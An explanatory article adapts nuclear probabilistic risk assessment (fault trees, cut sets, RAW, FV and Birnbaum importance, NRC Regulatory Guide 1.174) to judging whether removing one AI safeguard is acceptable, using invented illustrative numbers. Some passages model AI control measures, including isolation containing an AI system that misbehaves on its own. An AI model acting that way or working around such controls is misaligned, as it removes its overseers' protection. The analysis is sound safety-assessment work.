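# Evaluating the removal of a single AI safeguard with risk models

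## How a risk model represents a safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the harm of a catastrophic failure. Developers of AI systems use several at once. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what it writes, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and keep some systems off the internet. These measures have drawbacks. A filter, for example, uses computing power, delays every answer, and sometimes blocks ordinary biology questions from students. Someone may therefore propose removing a safeguard, and support the proposal by showing that the company's model of how a catastrophe could happen gives nearly the same risk estimate with and without it.

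That may be a good reason to drop the safeguard. To judge, the reader needs to know how the model represents the safeguard and how the analyst removed it from the model.

Models of this sort belong to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a set of methods for estimating how often a complicated system will fail disastrously when it has rarely or never done so. The founding work is the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). About 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States at the time, and none had ever had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. The study team, led by the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, therefore had to base its estimate on records of smaller failures, such as those of pumps, valves and operators. The work took three years and about four million dollars, and the team put the chance of a core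 meltdown at roughly one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

*WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), an NRC history named after the study's document number, recounts how a review committee in 1978 praised the study's methods but found that the team had badly underestimated its own uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and warned against uncritical use of absolute risk figures. Two months later, part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a small loss of coolant. The study had found that such losses were far more important than people had thought. PRA has been part of nuclear regulation since the accident.

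### Event trees and fault trees

The analyst starts by choosing a top event, the catastrophic outcome whose frequency or probability the model will estimate. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) warn in the NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, and one that is too specific makes it too narrow. For example, "AI causes harm" is too general, but an analyst can work with "An attack carried out with the system's help kills more than a thousand people."

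There are two ways to connect the top event to its causes, and most assessments use both. An event tree runs forwards in time from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard that might prevent the top event. In a reactor, for example, the initiating event might be a broken pipe. The tree branches on whether the emergency cooling works and, if it doesn't, branches again on whether the containment building holds. Each path through the tree is one possible accident.

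A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes, which are joined by logic gates. The output of an AND gate occurs only if every input occurs. In the handbook's example, a plant loses all its on-site direct-current power only if both diesel generators and the battery fail. An OR gate needs only one input. For example, a valve may be stuck closed because of a hardware fault, because someone forgot to reopen it, or because a test is under way. Rasmussen's team used event trees to lay out the accidents and fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail, even where no data existed on the failure of the whole system.

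Once the tree is complete, the analyst reduces it to minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a pump that fills a pressure tank. A pressure switch stops the pump when the tank is full, and if the switch sticks, a timer cuts the power after 60 seconds. The top event is a burst tank, and the tree has five minimal cut sets. Two are single failures, one in the tank wall (probability 5 in a million) and the other a stuck relay that controls the pump (30 in a million). The other three each pair a stuck pressure switch with one further failure, for instance in the timer. The analyst multiplies the two individual probabilities to get the probability of each pair, and the three pairs together come to only 16 in a billion.

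The probabilities of the five cut sets add up to about 35 in a million (the handbook prints 34), and the relay accounts for 86% of that. Adding them slightly overstates the total because two cut sets could occur at once, but the error is negligible with numbers this small. Multiplying probabilities requires a stronger assumption, that the failures are independent. This assumption is false when one shared cause disables several safeguards, which is called common-cause failure.

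According to the handbook, students who attempt this exercise most often jump straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch. They miss the relay, so their trees leave out most of the risk.

Initiating events have a frequency, a count per year that can be larger than one, while safeguard failures have a probability, a number between 0 and 1 with no unit of time. Multiplying a frequency by probabilities gives another frequency. For very rare events, frequency and probability are almost the same number. At a frequency of 0.0005 a year, the chance of at least one event in a given year is also very nearly 0.0005. The total frequency grows with the number of systems in operation. One core melt per 20,000 reactor-years meant one chance in 200 every year for the 100 reactors that planners expected by 1980. A frequency of once in 10,000 years also does not guarantee a long wait. The NRC study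 points out that such an event could happen this century, and that the rate holds only while the conditions behind it stay the same. Developers replace AI systems within months, so any yearly figure for them applies only to the arrangement in place now.

### Where AI safeguards sit in the tree

AI safeguards act at different points on the way to a catastrophe, and their position decides which number in the model they affect. The main kinds are these. (A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training; anyone who holds a copy can run the model.)

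| Safeguard | What it does | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and limits on access | Keep some capable attackers from getting an account | Ahead of the initiating event: fewer attempts a year |
| Refusal training | Makes the model decline dangerous requests | First branch after an attempt; one input to an AND gate |
| Input and output filters | Block dangerous requests or answers that a separate program detects | Another input to the same AND gate |
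| Account monitoring | Finds suspicious patterns across many conversations and closes the account | Another input to the same AND gate, usually later in time |
| Filtering of training data | Leaves the model with less dangerous knowledge | Last step: a successful attempt less often ends in catastrophe |
| Security of the model weights | Stops thieves from copying the model | A separate path, joined to the others by an OR gate |
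| Isolation from the internet, human approval of actions | Contain an AI system that acts harmfully without any attacker | An AND gate on a path that begins with the system's own misbehaviour |
| Emergency shutdown and incident response | Cut the harm short | After the other branches: less harm, or a smaller chance that it reaches the top event |

The table omits tests for dangerous capabilities because a test prevents harm only through what people do with the result. A test score doesn't measure risk either. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as an input to a risk model, not its output. The model adds the chain from the source of danger to the actual harm, with a likelihood for each link.

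Vesely and colleagues advise dividing the tree only down to the level for which data are obtainable. Refusal training therefore goes into the tree as a single event. Nobody can list its inner parts and give each a failure rate, as one can for a pump, but a team can attack the model a thousand times and count how often it complies.

A harder problem is that a fault tree, even one for machinery, includes only the faults its analyst thought credible. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that classical PRA fits AI poorly because it assumes that people can specify in advance how a system can fail. Language models work in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide the error, and reach their outputs by a logic that no one can inspect. A fault tree for an AI system will omit more than one for a reactor, but it is still worth drawing, if only because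 it makes the omissions easier to argue about.

### A small example

The following example is simple enough to work out by hand. Its numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real system.

A developer runs an AI system behind three safeguards: refusal training, an output filter and account monitoring. The top event in the risk model is a catastrophe caused with the system's help, and the risk model contains two paths to it.

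Path A is misuse. Each year 10 people with the necessary skill try to use the system for a catastrophic attack. Refusal training fails to stop an attempt with probability 0.1, so on average one attempt a year gets past it. The output filter fails with probability 0.05, which leaves one attempt every 20 years. Account monitoring fails with probability 0.2, which leaves one every 100 years. Even then most plots collapse for other reasons, and catastrophe follows in only 0.01 of the cases that pass all three safeguards. The frequency of Path A is

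10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or once in 10,000 years.

In Path B, someone steals the model weights and uses the copy to cause a catastrophe, at a frequency of 0.0004 per year. None of the three safeguards affects this path, because the thief runs the model on other computers, without the developer's filter and account monitoring, and can train the refusals away.

Either path is enough to cause the top event, so an OR gate joins them and their frequencies add. The baseline risk is the estimated frequency of the top event with every safeguard in place. Here it is 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years, and four fifths of it comes from theft.

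The example's fault tree has two minimal cut sets. One consists of a misuse attempt, the failure of all three safeguards, and the condition that catastrophe then follows. (The handbook's symbol for such a condition is the INHIBIT gate, used when a cause produces its effect only some of the time.) The other is the theft path, which the example treats as a single event. A real assessment would split it into the theft and what the thief manages to do afterwards.

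### What counts as removal

Each of the three safeguards in Path A has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when it is needed. An output filter may go through millions of harmless conversations without being needed, and the figure of 0.05 applies only to the rare occasions when a capable attacker is getting dangerous text out of the model. The figure should cover every reason the filter might not work on such an occasion, just as the stuck valve had several possible causes. The filter may misjudge the text, it may be offline during an update, or an employee may have exempted that customer from filtering. A developer who measures only the misjudgements, in a laboratory where the filter is always on, will get a figure that is too low.

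An analyst models the removal of a safeguard by setting its probability of failure on demand to 1 and leaving every other number unchanged. For the output filter, this probability rises from 0.05 to 1. The analyst then recalculates the top event and compares the result with the baseline. This comparison gives the importance measures, which quantify how much the modelled risk depends on one element.

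Setting a safeguard's failure probability to 1 is safer than deleting the safeguard from the fault tree. Under an AND gate, both give the same result, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Under an OR gate, setting the probability to 1 raises the calculated risk, while deleting the safeguard lowers it. Suppose account monitoring fails if the detection software misses a pattern or if staff ignore the alert. If an analyst deletes the software's box, the model calculates the risk as if the software never missed anything.

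The definition does not directly fit identity checks, because they act before the 10 attempts begin. To apply it, the analyst has to estimate how many capable people would try if there were no checks, and what share of them the checks fail to stop. If 40 people would try and the checks fail to stop a quarter of them, the 10 attempts become 40 × 0.25, and removing the checks again means replacing a probability, 0.25, with 1.

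Developers often do something milder than removal and describe it in the same words. The model treats these changes differently, as the output filter shows:

- If the developer weakens the filter, say by letting through more borderline answers, its failure probability rises to some value below 1, perhaps 0.15.
- If the developer replaces the filter with a cheaper one, the old figure goes to 1 and the new filter enters the tree with a figure of its own, perhaps 0.08. The evidence for 0.05 says nothing about the new filter, which needs its own tests.
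- If the developer narrows the filter's scope so that it covers only 80% of attempts, the average failure probability becomes 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24. That is nearly five times the original, and it will be worse if attackers find out which part is uncovered.
- If the developer switches the filter off for one month in the year, the yearly average is about 0.13. The average conceals that for the whole of that month the system runs exactly as if the filter had gone for good.

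A proposal should therefore state which of these it means. A calculation for a narrower scope can't support a full removal, and a proposal to turn the safeguard off temporarily needs an end date before anyone can estimate its effect on risk.

The definition's assumption that every other number stays the same is questionable. Vesely and colleagues insist that a changed design is a new system and needs a new analysis. Their example is a four-engined aircraft that loses an engine and then also lands differently. AI safeguards depend on one another in a similar way. If the monitoring team works partly from the output filter's alerts, removing the filter also raises monitoring's failure probability above 0.2, and the analyst has to change both numbers.

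## Calculating the effect of removing one safeguard

Removing the output filter in the example raises the risk from misuse to 10 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 a year. Theft still adds 0.0004, so the total is 0.0024 a year, or about once in 420 years, compared with a baseline of once in 2,000 years.

The developer then has to choose how to report this result. Removing the filter adds 0.0019 catastrophes a year and makes a catastrophe 4.8 times as frequent, but only a fifth of the present risk passes through the filter. All three statements are true, but a board that hears only the last one is much more likely to approve the removal.

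### The formulas

In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, Laitonen and Niemelä of the Finnish nuclear regulator write the total risk R as a straight line. Choose one safeguard, and let p be its probability of failure on demand:

R = a × p + b

Here a × p is the sum of the minimal cut sets that contain the safeguard's failure, and b is the sum of the others. For the output filter, a is 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, and b is 0.0004, from the theft path. With p at 0.05, the baseline risk R is 0.002 × 0.05 + 0.0004 = 0.0005.

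Setting p to 1 gives R₁ = a + b, the risk without the safeguard. Setting p to 0 gives R₀ = b, the risk with a perfect safeguard that never fails. The usual importance measures come from comparing these values:

- Risk increase = R₁ − R. How many more catastrophes a year should the developer expect after removing the safeguard?
- Risk achievement worth (RAW) = R₁ / R. By what factor would the removal multiply the risk?
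- Risk reduction worth (RRW) = R / R₀. By what factor would the risk shrink if the safeguard never failed?
- Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) = (a × p) / R. What share of the present risk passes through cut sets in which the safeguard fails?
- Birnbaum importance = R₁ − R₀ = a. How much does the risk differ between a safeguard that always fails and one that always works?

The following table gives all of them for the example.

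| | Refusal training | Output filter | Account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure on demand (p) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Risk without the safeguard, per year (R₁) | 0.0014 | 0.0024 | 0.0009 |
| Risk with a perfect safeguard, per year (R₀) | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Risk increase, per year | 0.0009 | 0.0019 | 0.0004 |
| RAW | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| RRW | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| FV | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
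| Birnbaum importance, per year | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |

The filter's Birnbaum importance of 0.002 a year means that about once in 500 years, everything else that could stop an attempt fails, and the attempt ends in catastrophe unless the filter works. It is also the slope of the line relating risk to the filter's failure probability, so it can be used to calculate the effect of changes milder than removal. If the developer loosens the filter so that its failure probability rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the risk grows by 0.10 × 0.002 = 0.0002 a year. A cheaper filter that fails with probability 0.08 adds 0.00006 a year. Applying the filter to only 80% of attempts raises the overall failure probability to 0.24 and adds 0.00038 a year.

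Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, define FV more strictly than the list does, as the probability that at least one cut set containing the failure has occurred, given that the top event has occurred. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, discuss FV alongside a related measure, the fractional contribution, which is the share of the risk that would disappear if the failure became impossible. For events as rare as these, the two measures are practically equal, and both can be calculated as 1 − 1/RRW.

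The formulas also work for identity checks. If the checks fail with probability 0.25, removing them raises the total to 0.0008 a year, an increase of 0.0003 and a RAW of 1.6. The formulas don't work for the attempts themselves. *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) points out that RAW is in principle undefined for initiating events, which have frequencies rather than probabilities. Setting the number of attempts to 1 would reduce it from 10 and lower the calculated risk.

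### Where the measures came from

Birnbaum importance is the oldest of these measures. According to Haugen and Rausand, Zygmunt William Birnbaum proposed it in 1969. According to Zhu's *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2004), William Vesely introduced FV, and Fussell applied it in 1975.

RAW and RRW come from *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report that Battelle Columbus Laboratories prepared for the NRC to evaluate the importance of a reactor's containment and safety functions. The report defined two measures because it had two uses in mind. RRW is for choosing which features to improve, and ranks them by how much further the risk could fall. To identify the features that most need maintenance and reliability checks, RAW ranks them by how much the present level of risk depends on them.

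In *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (*Nuclear Technology*, 1985), Vesely and Davis applied the method to risk assessments from an NRC research programme. The values varied by orders of magnitude, both within one plant and between plants. The features that mattered most for reducing risk were not necessarily those that mattered most for keeping it at its current level.

Vrbanić and colleagues note that the 1983 report defined each measure as both a ratio and a difference. The risk increase is therefore the difference form of RAW and is just as old as the ratio, though in practice RAW usually means the ratio. The measures have hardly changed since then. The *CSA Tutorial* (2026) from EPRI, the US utilities' research institute, lists FV, RAW, RRW and Birnbaum as the common ones.

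### Safeguards on the same path have the same FV

FV is a poor measure for deciding whether to remove a safeguard, although *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) describes it as the most commonly used importance measure in fault trees. In the table, all three safeguards have an FV of 0.2, but removing the filter adds nearly five times as much risk as removing account monitoring.

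This is because a × p is the frequency of the whole misuse path, 0.0001 a year, whichever of the three safeguards the analyst picks. Zhu writes that events that appear in the same cut sets generally have the same FV, even if their probabilities differ.

A low FV also doesn't mean that the safeguard does little. Without any of the three safeguards, 10 attempts a year with a 0.01 chance of success would produce a catastrophe every 10 years on average. Together, the safeguards reduce that rate by a factor of a thousand. FV is a share of the risk that remains, and a safeguard's FV falls as that safeguard improves. If the developer improved the filter until it failed half as often, its FV would drop from 0.2 to 0.11, while its RAW would rise from 4.8 to 5.3. Someone who read FV as a measure of usefulness would wrongly conclude that the improvement had made the filter less useful.

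FV becomes informative once the reader also knows the failure probability. Laitonen and Niemelä derive a formula that connects the two to RAW:

RAW = 1 + FV × (1/p − 1)

For the filter, the RAW is 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8, and for monitoring it is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8. A proposal that reports both a low FV and a low RAW has not supplied two independent pieces of evidence, because anyone who knows p can calculate either figure from the other.

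### The least reliable safeguard looks cheapest to remove

Removing a safeguard that fails with probability p multiplies the frequency of its path by 1/p. Without monitoring, which fails one time in five, misuse becomes 5 times as frequent. Without refusal training it becomes 10 times as frequent, and without the filter 20 times. On any single path, removing the safeguard that fails most often therefore increases risk the least.

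For the same reason, Vrbanić and colleagues show that RAW can't exceed 1/p. An unreliable component therefore can't have a very large RAW, because the baseline already includes its frequent failures.

This ranking is reasonable if a developer must give up one of three equally costly safeguards on a path, since it should keep the two that work best. But the risk after removal is a + b, and neither term includes p. Without monitoring, the total is 0.0009 a year whether monitoring used to fail 20% of the time or 2%. The total depends on how well refusal training and the filter work, how many people try, and how likely theft is. If the filter actually fails with probability 0.2 instead of 0.05, removing monitoring adds 0.0016 a year, four times the figure in the table.

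A developer who wants to drop monitoring should therefore put most of its testing effort into the safeguards that would stay, rather than into showing that monitoring performs badly.

Haugen and Rausand suggest that the analyst start with rough estimates, calculate the Birnbaum importance of each element, and then look for good data on the elements where it is highest. In the example, the analyst would look for data on the filter first and refusal training second.

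The ranking also makes removing a safeguard look less risky if the safeguard has already been weakened. Suppose the developer cuts the monitoring team until monitoring fails half the time, which raises the risk by 0.00015 to 0.00065 a year. Removing the rest of the monitoring now adds only 0.00025, so the second proposal looks much better than it would have before the cuts, even though the risk still ends up at 0.0009 a year. A reviewer can avoid this by asking for the increase over the last baseline that someone deliberately approved, as well as over the current one.

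### Ratios depend on unrelated risk

Suppose the developer secures its model weights so well that theft is no longer a realistic path to catastrophe. The baseline risk falls from 0.0005 to 0.0001 a year, all of it from misuse. Removing monitoring now raises the total from 0.0001 to 0.0005. Monitoring's RAW therefore rises from 1.8 to 5, although the risk increase is still 0.0004 a year.

Monitoring still stops the same attempts as before, and removing it would still lead to the same number of additional catastrophes. Only the denominator of the RAW has changed. Nuclear guidelines often treat a RAW above 2 as a sign that an element is important for safety. By that rule, monitoring would have gone from unimportant to important because computer security improved.

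Poor security can also make the ratio look reassuring, because it raises the baseline risk. If theft were ten times as frequent as in the example, the baseline would be 0.0041 a year, and the RAW of monitoring would fall to about 1.1. A company in that position could truthfully announce that dropping its monitoring raises the risk of catastrophe by "only 10%". The percentage would be low only because the risk was already high.

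Laitonen and Niemelä found the same behaviour in machinery. Their example is a water line with one pump and one valve. The pump fails with probability 0.01 and the pipe with probability 0.00001. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel reduces the system's failure probability from about 0.01 to about 0.00002. The pipe is as reliable as before, and a break in it still disables the whole system, but its RAW rises from 99 to 47,400 and its FV from 0.001 to 0.47. If the pipe is then made ten times more reliable, the RAW and FV of every pump and valve rise, although the pumps and valves themselves haven't changed.

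The pipe's Birnbaum importance stays at 1 throughout. Laitonen and Niemelä therefore recommend reporting Birnbaum importance and the failure probability p instead of RAW and FV. Haugen and Rausand mention the objection that Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on the element's own probability, which an importance measure arguably should take into account. Reporting both figures addresses this objection. The two figures are also enough to calculate the effect of a removal, because the risk increase is the Birnbaum importance multiplied by 1 − p.

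RAW is still worth looking at. Vrbanić and colleagues treat a high value as a warning that a system relies too heavily on one very reliable feature. They compare two ways of halving the risk from a system with a single safety feature that fails one time in ten. Making the feature twice as reliable raises its RAW from 10 to 20. Adding a backup that works only half the time gives the same total risk but leaves the first feature's RAW at 10. They call the first result less balanced because everything still depends on one feature, which might deteriorate. The ratio is a sensible way to judge how risk is distributed within one system, but not whether the system would be safe enough without a safeguard.

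The developer should use the risk increase for that decision. A RAW of 4.8 adds 0.0019 catastrophes a year to a baseline of 0.0005, but only about four in a million to a baseline of one in a million. People who might die in the catastrophe have reason to care about the number of additional catastrophes, and the developer can weigh that number against the benefits of removal or compare it with a limit agreed in advance. The developer should report the new total next to the increase, so that no one overlooks a baseline that is already too high.

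Nuclear authorities reached much the same view. The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advised that such decisions are best made by evaluating each option's effect on a measure like core damage frequency, the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor-year. ACRS's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) also calls the choice of an importance measure somewhat arbitrary. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers the use of risk calculations to justify changes to a plant. In an earlier revision, the NRC warned that importance measures "do not directly relate to changes in risk" and preferred that the analyst recalculate the risk itself.

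Nuclear engineers use importance measures because they can't always calculate the new total. For example, a plant may want to relax quality requirements on a large group of valves and pumps, but no one knows how much more often each would fail as a result. Engineers therefore use the measures to sort the components into more and less significant groups. An AI developer that proposes to switch off one filter knows that the filter's failure probability would become 1, so it can quickly calculate the new total.

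### A perfect safeguard is the wrong comparison

A safeguard can contribute a lot even when there is little room to improve it, which defenders of a removal sometimes overlook. In the example, even a flawless filter would reduce the risk by only 20%, from 0.0005 to 0.0004 a year. That 20% is the gain from perfecting the filter and doesn't measure how much the current filter already reduces the risk.

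Replacing the present filter with a perfect one lowers the risk by a × p, while removing it raises the risk by a × (1 − p). The increase is (1 − p)/p times the reduction. This ratio is 4 for monitoring, 9 for refusal training, 19 for the filter, and 999 for a safeguard that fails once in a thousand demands.

A parachute is an extreme example. If it opens 999 times in 1,000, perfecting it would save one more jumper per thousand, but removing it would kill almost all of the other 999. As a safeguard gets better, perfecting it would help less and removing it would do more harm, so having little room for improvement is the weakest reason to remove the safeguards that work best.

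RRW is useful for its original purpose, which is choosing what to improve. In the example, eliminating theft would reduce the risk from 0.0005 to 0.0001 a year, an RRW of 5, compared with 1.25 for perfecting any one of the three safeguards against misuse. If the costs are similar, a developer should therefore improve the security of the weights first. *Consideration of quantitative risk reduction and risk achievement measures* (Vrbanic and Basic, 2024) still divides importance into the potential for risk to fall and the potential for it to rise, and a proposal to remove a safeguard belongs to the second category.

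Even very low values of RRW and FV can't justify removing a safeguard on their own. Since FV equals 1 − 1/RRW, arguing that a perfect safeguard would help little is equivalent to arguing from a low FV. The reader also needs p, and with p it is easier to calculate the risk increase directly.

### Safeguards that drop out of the calculation

All of this assumes that the safeguard appears in the list of cut sets, but in a large model it may not. A reactor model can generate so many combinations of failures that analysts set a truncation limit to keep the calculation manageable, and the software drops every cut set whose frequency is below that limit.

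The limit is usually very low. Under the NRC guide, it should keep at least 95% of the core damage frequency, which may put it between one in a trillion and one in a hundred million per reactor-year. The discarded cut sets add very little to the total, but they can matter a great deal when a safeguard is removed, since a cut set may be rare only because it includes the failure of a very reliable safeguard.

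A temporary third path in the example, again with invented numbers, illustrates this. Once every 10 years, an AI system working inside the company starts on a course of action that could end in catastrophe. Isolation from the internet fails to contain it with probability 0.001, and a failure then leads to catastrophe with probability 0.02. The frequency of this path is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.000002 a year, or 0.4% of the total.

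Setting the truncation limit at 0.00001 a year drops the third path but keeps 99.6% of the risk, so the baseline estimate is still very accurate. But isolation disappears from the model along with that path, so the software will calculate an FV of 0, a RAW of 1 and a risk increase of 0 for it. Removing isolation would actually make the third path 1,000 times as frequent and add about 0.002 a year to the risk. That is slightly more than removing the output filter would add, and the output filter has the largest risk increase in the table.

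Research on reactor models confirms that this is a practical problem. Zhu warns that standard software calculates FV, RAW and RRW from the truncated model, which can make them much too low or much too high. Duflot, Bérenguer and colleagues (2009), in *A min cut-set-wise truncation procedure for importance measures computation*, argue that analysts calculating importance measures need to re-examine truncation methods designed for estimating total risk. Čepin, in *Method for Setting up the Truncation Limit of Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, found in worked examples that stricter requirements for the truncation limit could reduce relative errors by more than a factor of ten.

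The safest remedy is to set the safeguard's failure probability to 1 in the fault tree and solve the tree again before truncating. In the example, the path through isolation then has a frequency of 0.002 a year, which is well above the truncation limit, so it is kept.

Solving the model again also avoids a smaller error in the opposite direction. Laitonen and Niemelä note that software may approximate RAW by setting the probability to 1 in the finished list of cut sets, without simplifying the list. Suppose one cut set consists of failures X and Y, and another of Y and Z. If X is certain, Y alone is enough to cause the top event, so the second cut set is redundant and software that still counts it will overstate the risk.

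Most AI risk models will be small enough to solve without truncation, but an analyst can cause the same problem by leaving out a path that looks negligible or a safeguard that everyone trusts. According to the NRC guide, elements left out for such reasons may still be significant for safety, and plants should consider them separately. The analyst should therefore check that the model includes the safeguard and every path it protects before using any result, especially an increase of exactly zero, which usually means that something is missing.

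## How nuclear regulators judge a calculated increase in risk

Once a developer has calculated the risk increase, it has to decide whether the increase is small enough to accept. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made decisions like this since the 1990s, when reactor owners began using risk models to argue that some requirements were unnecessary. The NRC first published its method in 1998 as Regulatory Guide 1.174. The third revision, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), appears to be current. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, still cites it.

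The method is risk-informed, which means that the calculated risk is one input among several. In a risk-based decision, the calculated risk alone would settle the matter. Under the guide, a proposed change to a plant has to satisfy five principles:

1. It complies with current regulations, unless the plant is explicitly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, the use of several successive safeguards so that safety does not rest on any one of them.
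3. It keeps sufficient safety margins. For example, equipment still meets the engineering codes with room for error in the analysis.
4. If it increases risk, the increase is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The plant monitors the effects afterwards.

Only the fourth principle depends on the size of the calculated increase. The NRC can therefore refuse a change that adds almost nothing to the calculated risk, for instance because it would leave the plant relying on a single barrier.

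The plant has to justify the change, so the NRC can reject it without showing that it is dangerous. The NRC also expects the plant to consider why each requirement exists before proposing to relax it, and to use the same risk analysis to look for requirements that should be stricter.

### How small is small enough

The guide measures risk by core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF), which is the frequency of accidents that release a lot of radioactivity before emergency measures can protect people nearby. Both are necessary because a change that weakens only the containment building could leave CDF unchanged while making such a release much more likely.

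| Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Increase in LERF per reactor-year | How the NRC responds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the change, usually without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers the change only if total CDF is below 1 in 10,000 and total LERF below 1 in 100,000 |
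| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Would not normally consider the change |

A change has to pass on both measures. Even if a change falls in the top row, the NRC wants the plant to concentrate on reducing its total risk if there are signs that this risk is well above the limits in the middle row.

These numbers come from safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986, under which the risk from reactors should be no more than 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. CDF is a proxy for the risk of eventually dying from cancer after an accident, and LERF for the risk of dying soon after one.

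Suppose a change would add 0.000005 a year to the CDF of either of two plants. The first has a CDF of 0.00002 a year, so the change falls in the middle row and the NRC will consider it. The second has a CDF of 0.0002 a year, which is above the limit, so the NRC will not consider the change there. Judged by RAW, the change would look better at the second plant, because its higher baseline makes the ratio smaller.

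An AI developer can copy this structure but not the numerical limits. A reactor core can melt without killing anyone nearby, while the top event in an AI risk model is a catastrophe by definition, so the limits for AI should if anything be stricter. The running example exceeds even the nuclear limits. Its baseline risk of 0.0005 a year is five times the limit on total CDF, and dropping account monitoring would add 0.0004, which is 40 times the largest increase in CDF that the NRC would normally consider.

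### Who may bend the limits

The NRC says the boundaries between the rows are deliberately blurry. Its reviewers examine a change more closely as the calculated increase in risk nears a boundary. If the increase is slightly over, the company that runs the plant can argue that its model was too pessimistic or left out some benefit, but it should then also check for harms the model left out, such as extra work for the operators.

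When the result is close to a limit, the plant's operator should also explain what benefit justifies the increase and whether it could make the change with less added risk. The operator should report the combined effect of earlier changes too.

Only the regulator has this flexibility. Some plants may approve certain changes themselves, but they must treat the limits as firm and send any case that exceeds them to the NRC. AI developers usually approve their own safeguard removals, so firm limits are the appropriate model for them.

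A plant can also combine several changes in one request, so that an improvement offsets a relaxation. The NRC attaches conditions because a bad trade may not be visible in the total. The changes should normally be related, and the plant has to calculate the effect of each one that adds risk. Together, the changes should not increase the risk from accident sequences that are already significant. The plant also should not accept more risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in return for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes.

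In the AI example, a developer might offer to eliminate theft of the model weights in exchange for permission to drop account monitoring. Eliminating theft would lower the risk by 0.0004 a year and dropping monitoring would raise it by 0.0004, so the total would stay the same. But misuse, which already accounts for a fifth of the risk, would become five times as frequent. This would violate the NRC's condition on significant sequences, and the developer could secure the weights without dropping monitoring.

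### What the plant has to show about defence in depth

The NRC divides a reactor's defences into four layers. The plant's design makes dangerous events less likely, safety systems prevent those events from damaging the core, the containment holds the radioactive material if the core is damaged, and emergency plans protect the public if some escapes. The 2018 revision greatly expanded the guidance on how a plant should judge the effect of a change on these layers. It lists seven considerations:

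1. The layers stay in reasonable balance. They don't need to be equally strong, but no layer should become much less effective.
2. The plant doesn't rely too heavily on procedures, such as additional inspections, to make up for weaker equipment.
3. Systems keep enough redundancy (spare equipment), independence (no shared supports) and diversity (different working principles or manufacturers). How much is enough depends on how often the plant needs the system and how bad its failure would be.
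4. The plant keeps adequate defences against common-cause failure.
5. Several physical barriers still separate the radioactive material from the public.
6. The plant keeps sufficient defences against human error.
7. The plant still meets the intent of its design criteria.

A plant can use its risk model as evidence on these points, but the model is not enough. To show that the layers remain balanced, for example, the plant also needs traditional engineering arguments, because defence in depth is supposed to protect against failures that nobody has foreseen, which the model therefore omits.

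The second consideration also applies to an AI company that replaces an automatic output filter with a promise that staff will read more conversation logs, because the company has exchanged an engineered safeguard for a procedure. The NRC would not forbid every such exchange at a nuclear plant, but it prefers engineered systems and would ask the operator to show that the plant didn't depend too much on the procedure.

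According to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade association, objected in 2017 that the draft's seven "factors" might be too prescriptive. The NRC renamed them "considerations". The institute also wanted to delete the seventh because nobody had defined the intent of the design criteria and plants already had to obey the regulations, but the NRC kept it.

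The institute also asked whether small effects on several considerations could add up to a significant loss of defence in depth. The NRC agreed that they could and changed the text. A plant therefore can't pass just by showing that the effect on each of the seven considerations is small.

### Monitoring after the change

A calculation made before a change relies on assumptions about how equipment will perform afterwards. The NRC expects the plant to check those assumptions and to detect any decline in performance long before it could harm the public. If a component fails or performs worse than expected, the plant should find the cause and check similar components elsewhere. When the evidence is uncertain, the plant should introduce the change in stages. It doesn't have to send the monitoring results to the NRC but must keep them for inspectors.

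Some performance cannot be observed directly because nobody can stage a real accident. In those cases, the NRC accepts the closest available substitute, such as tests under similar conditions or training exercises.

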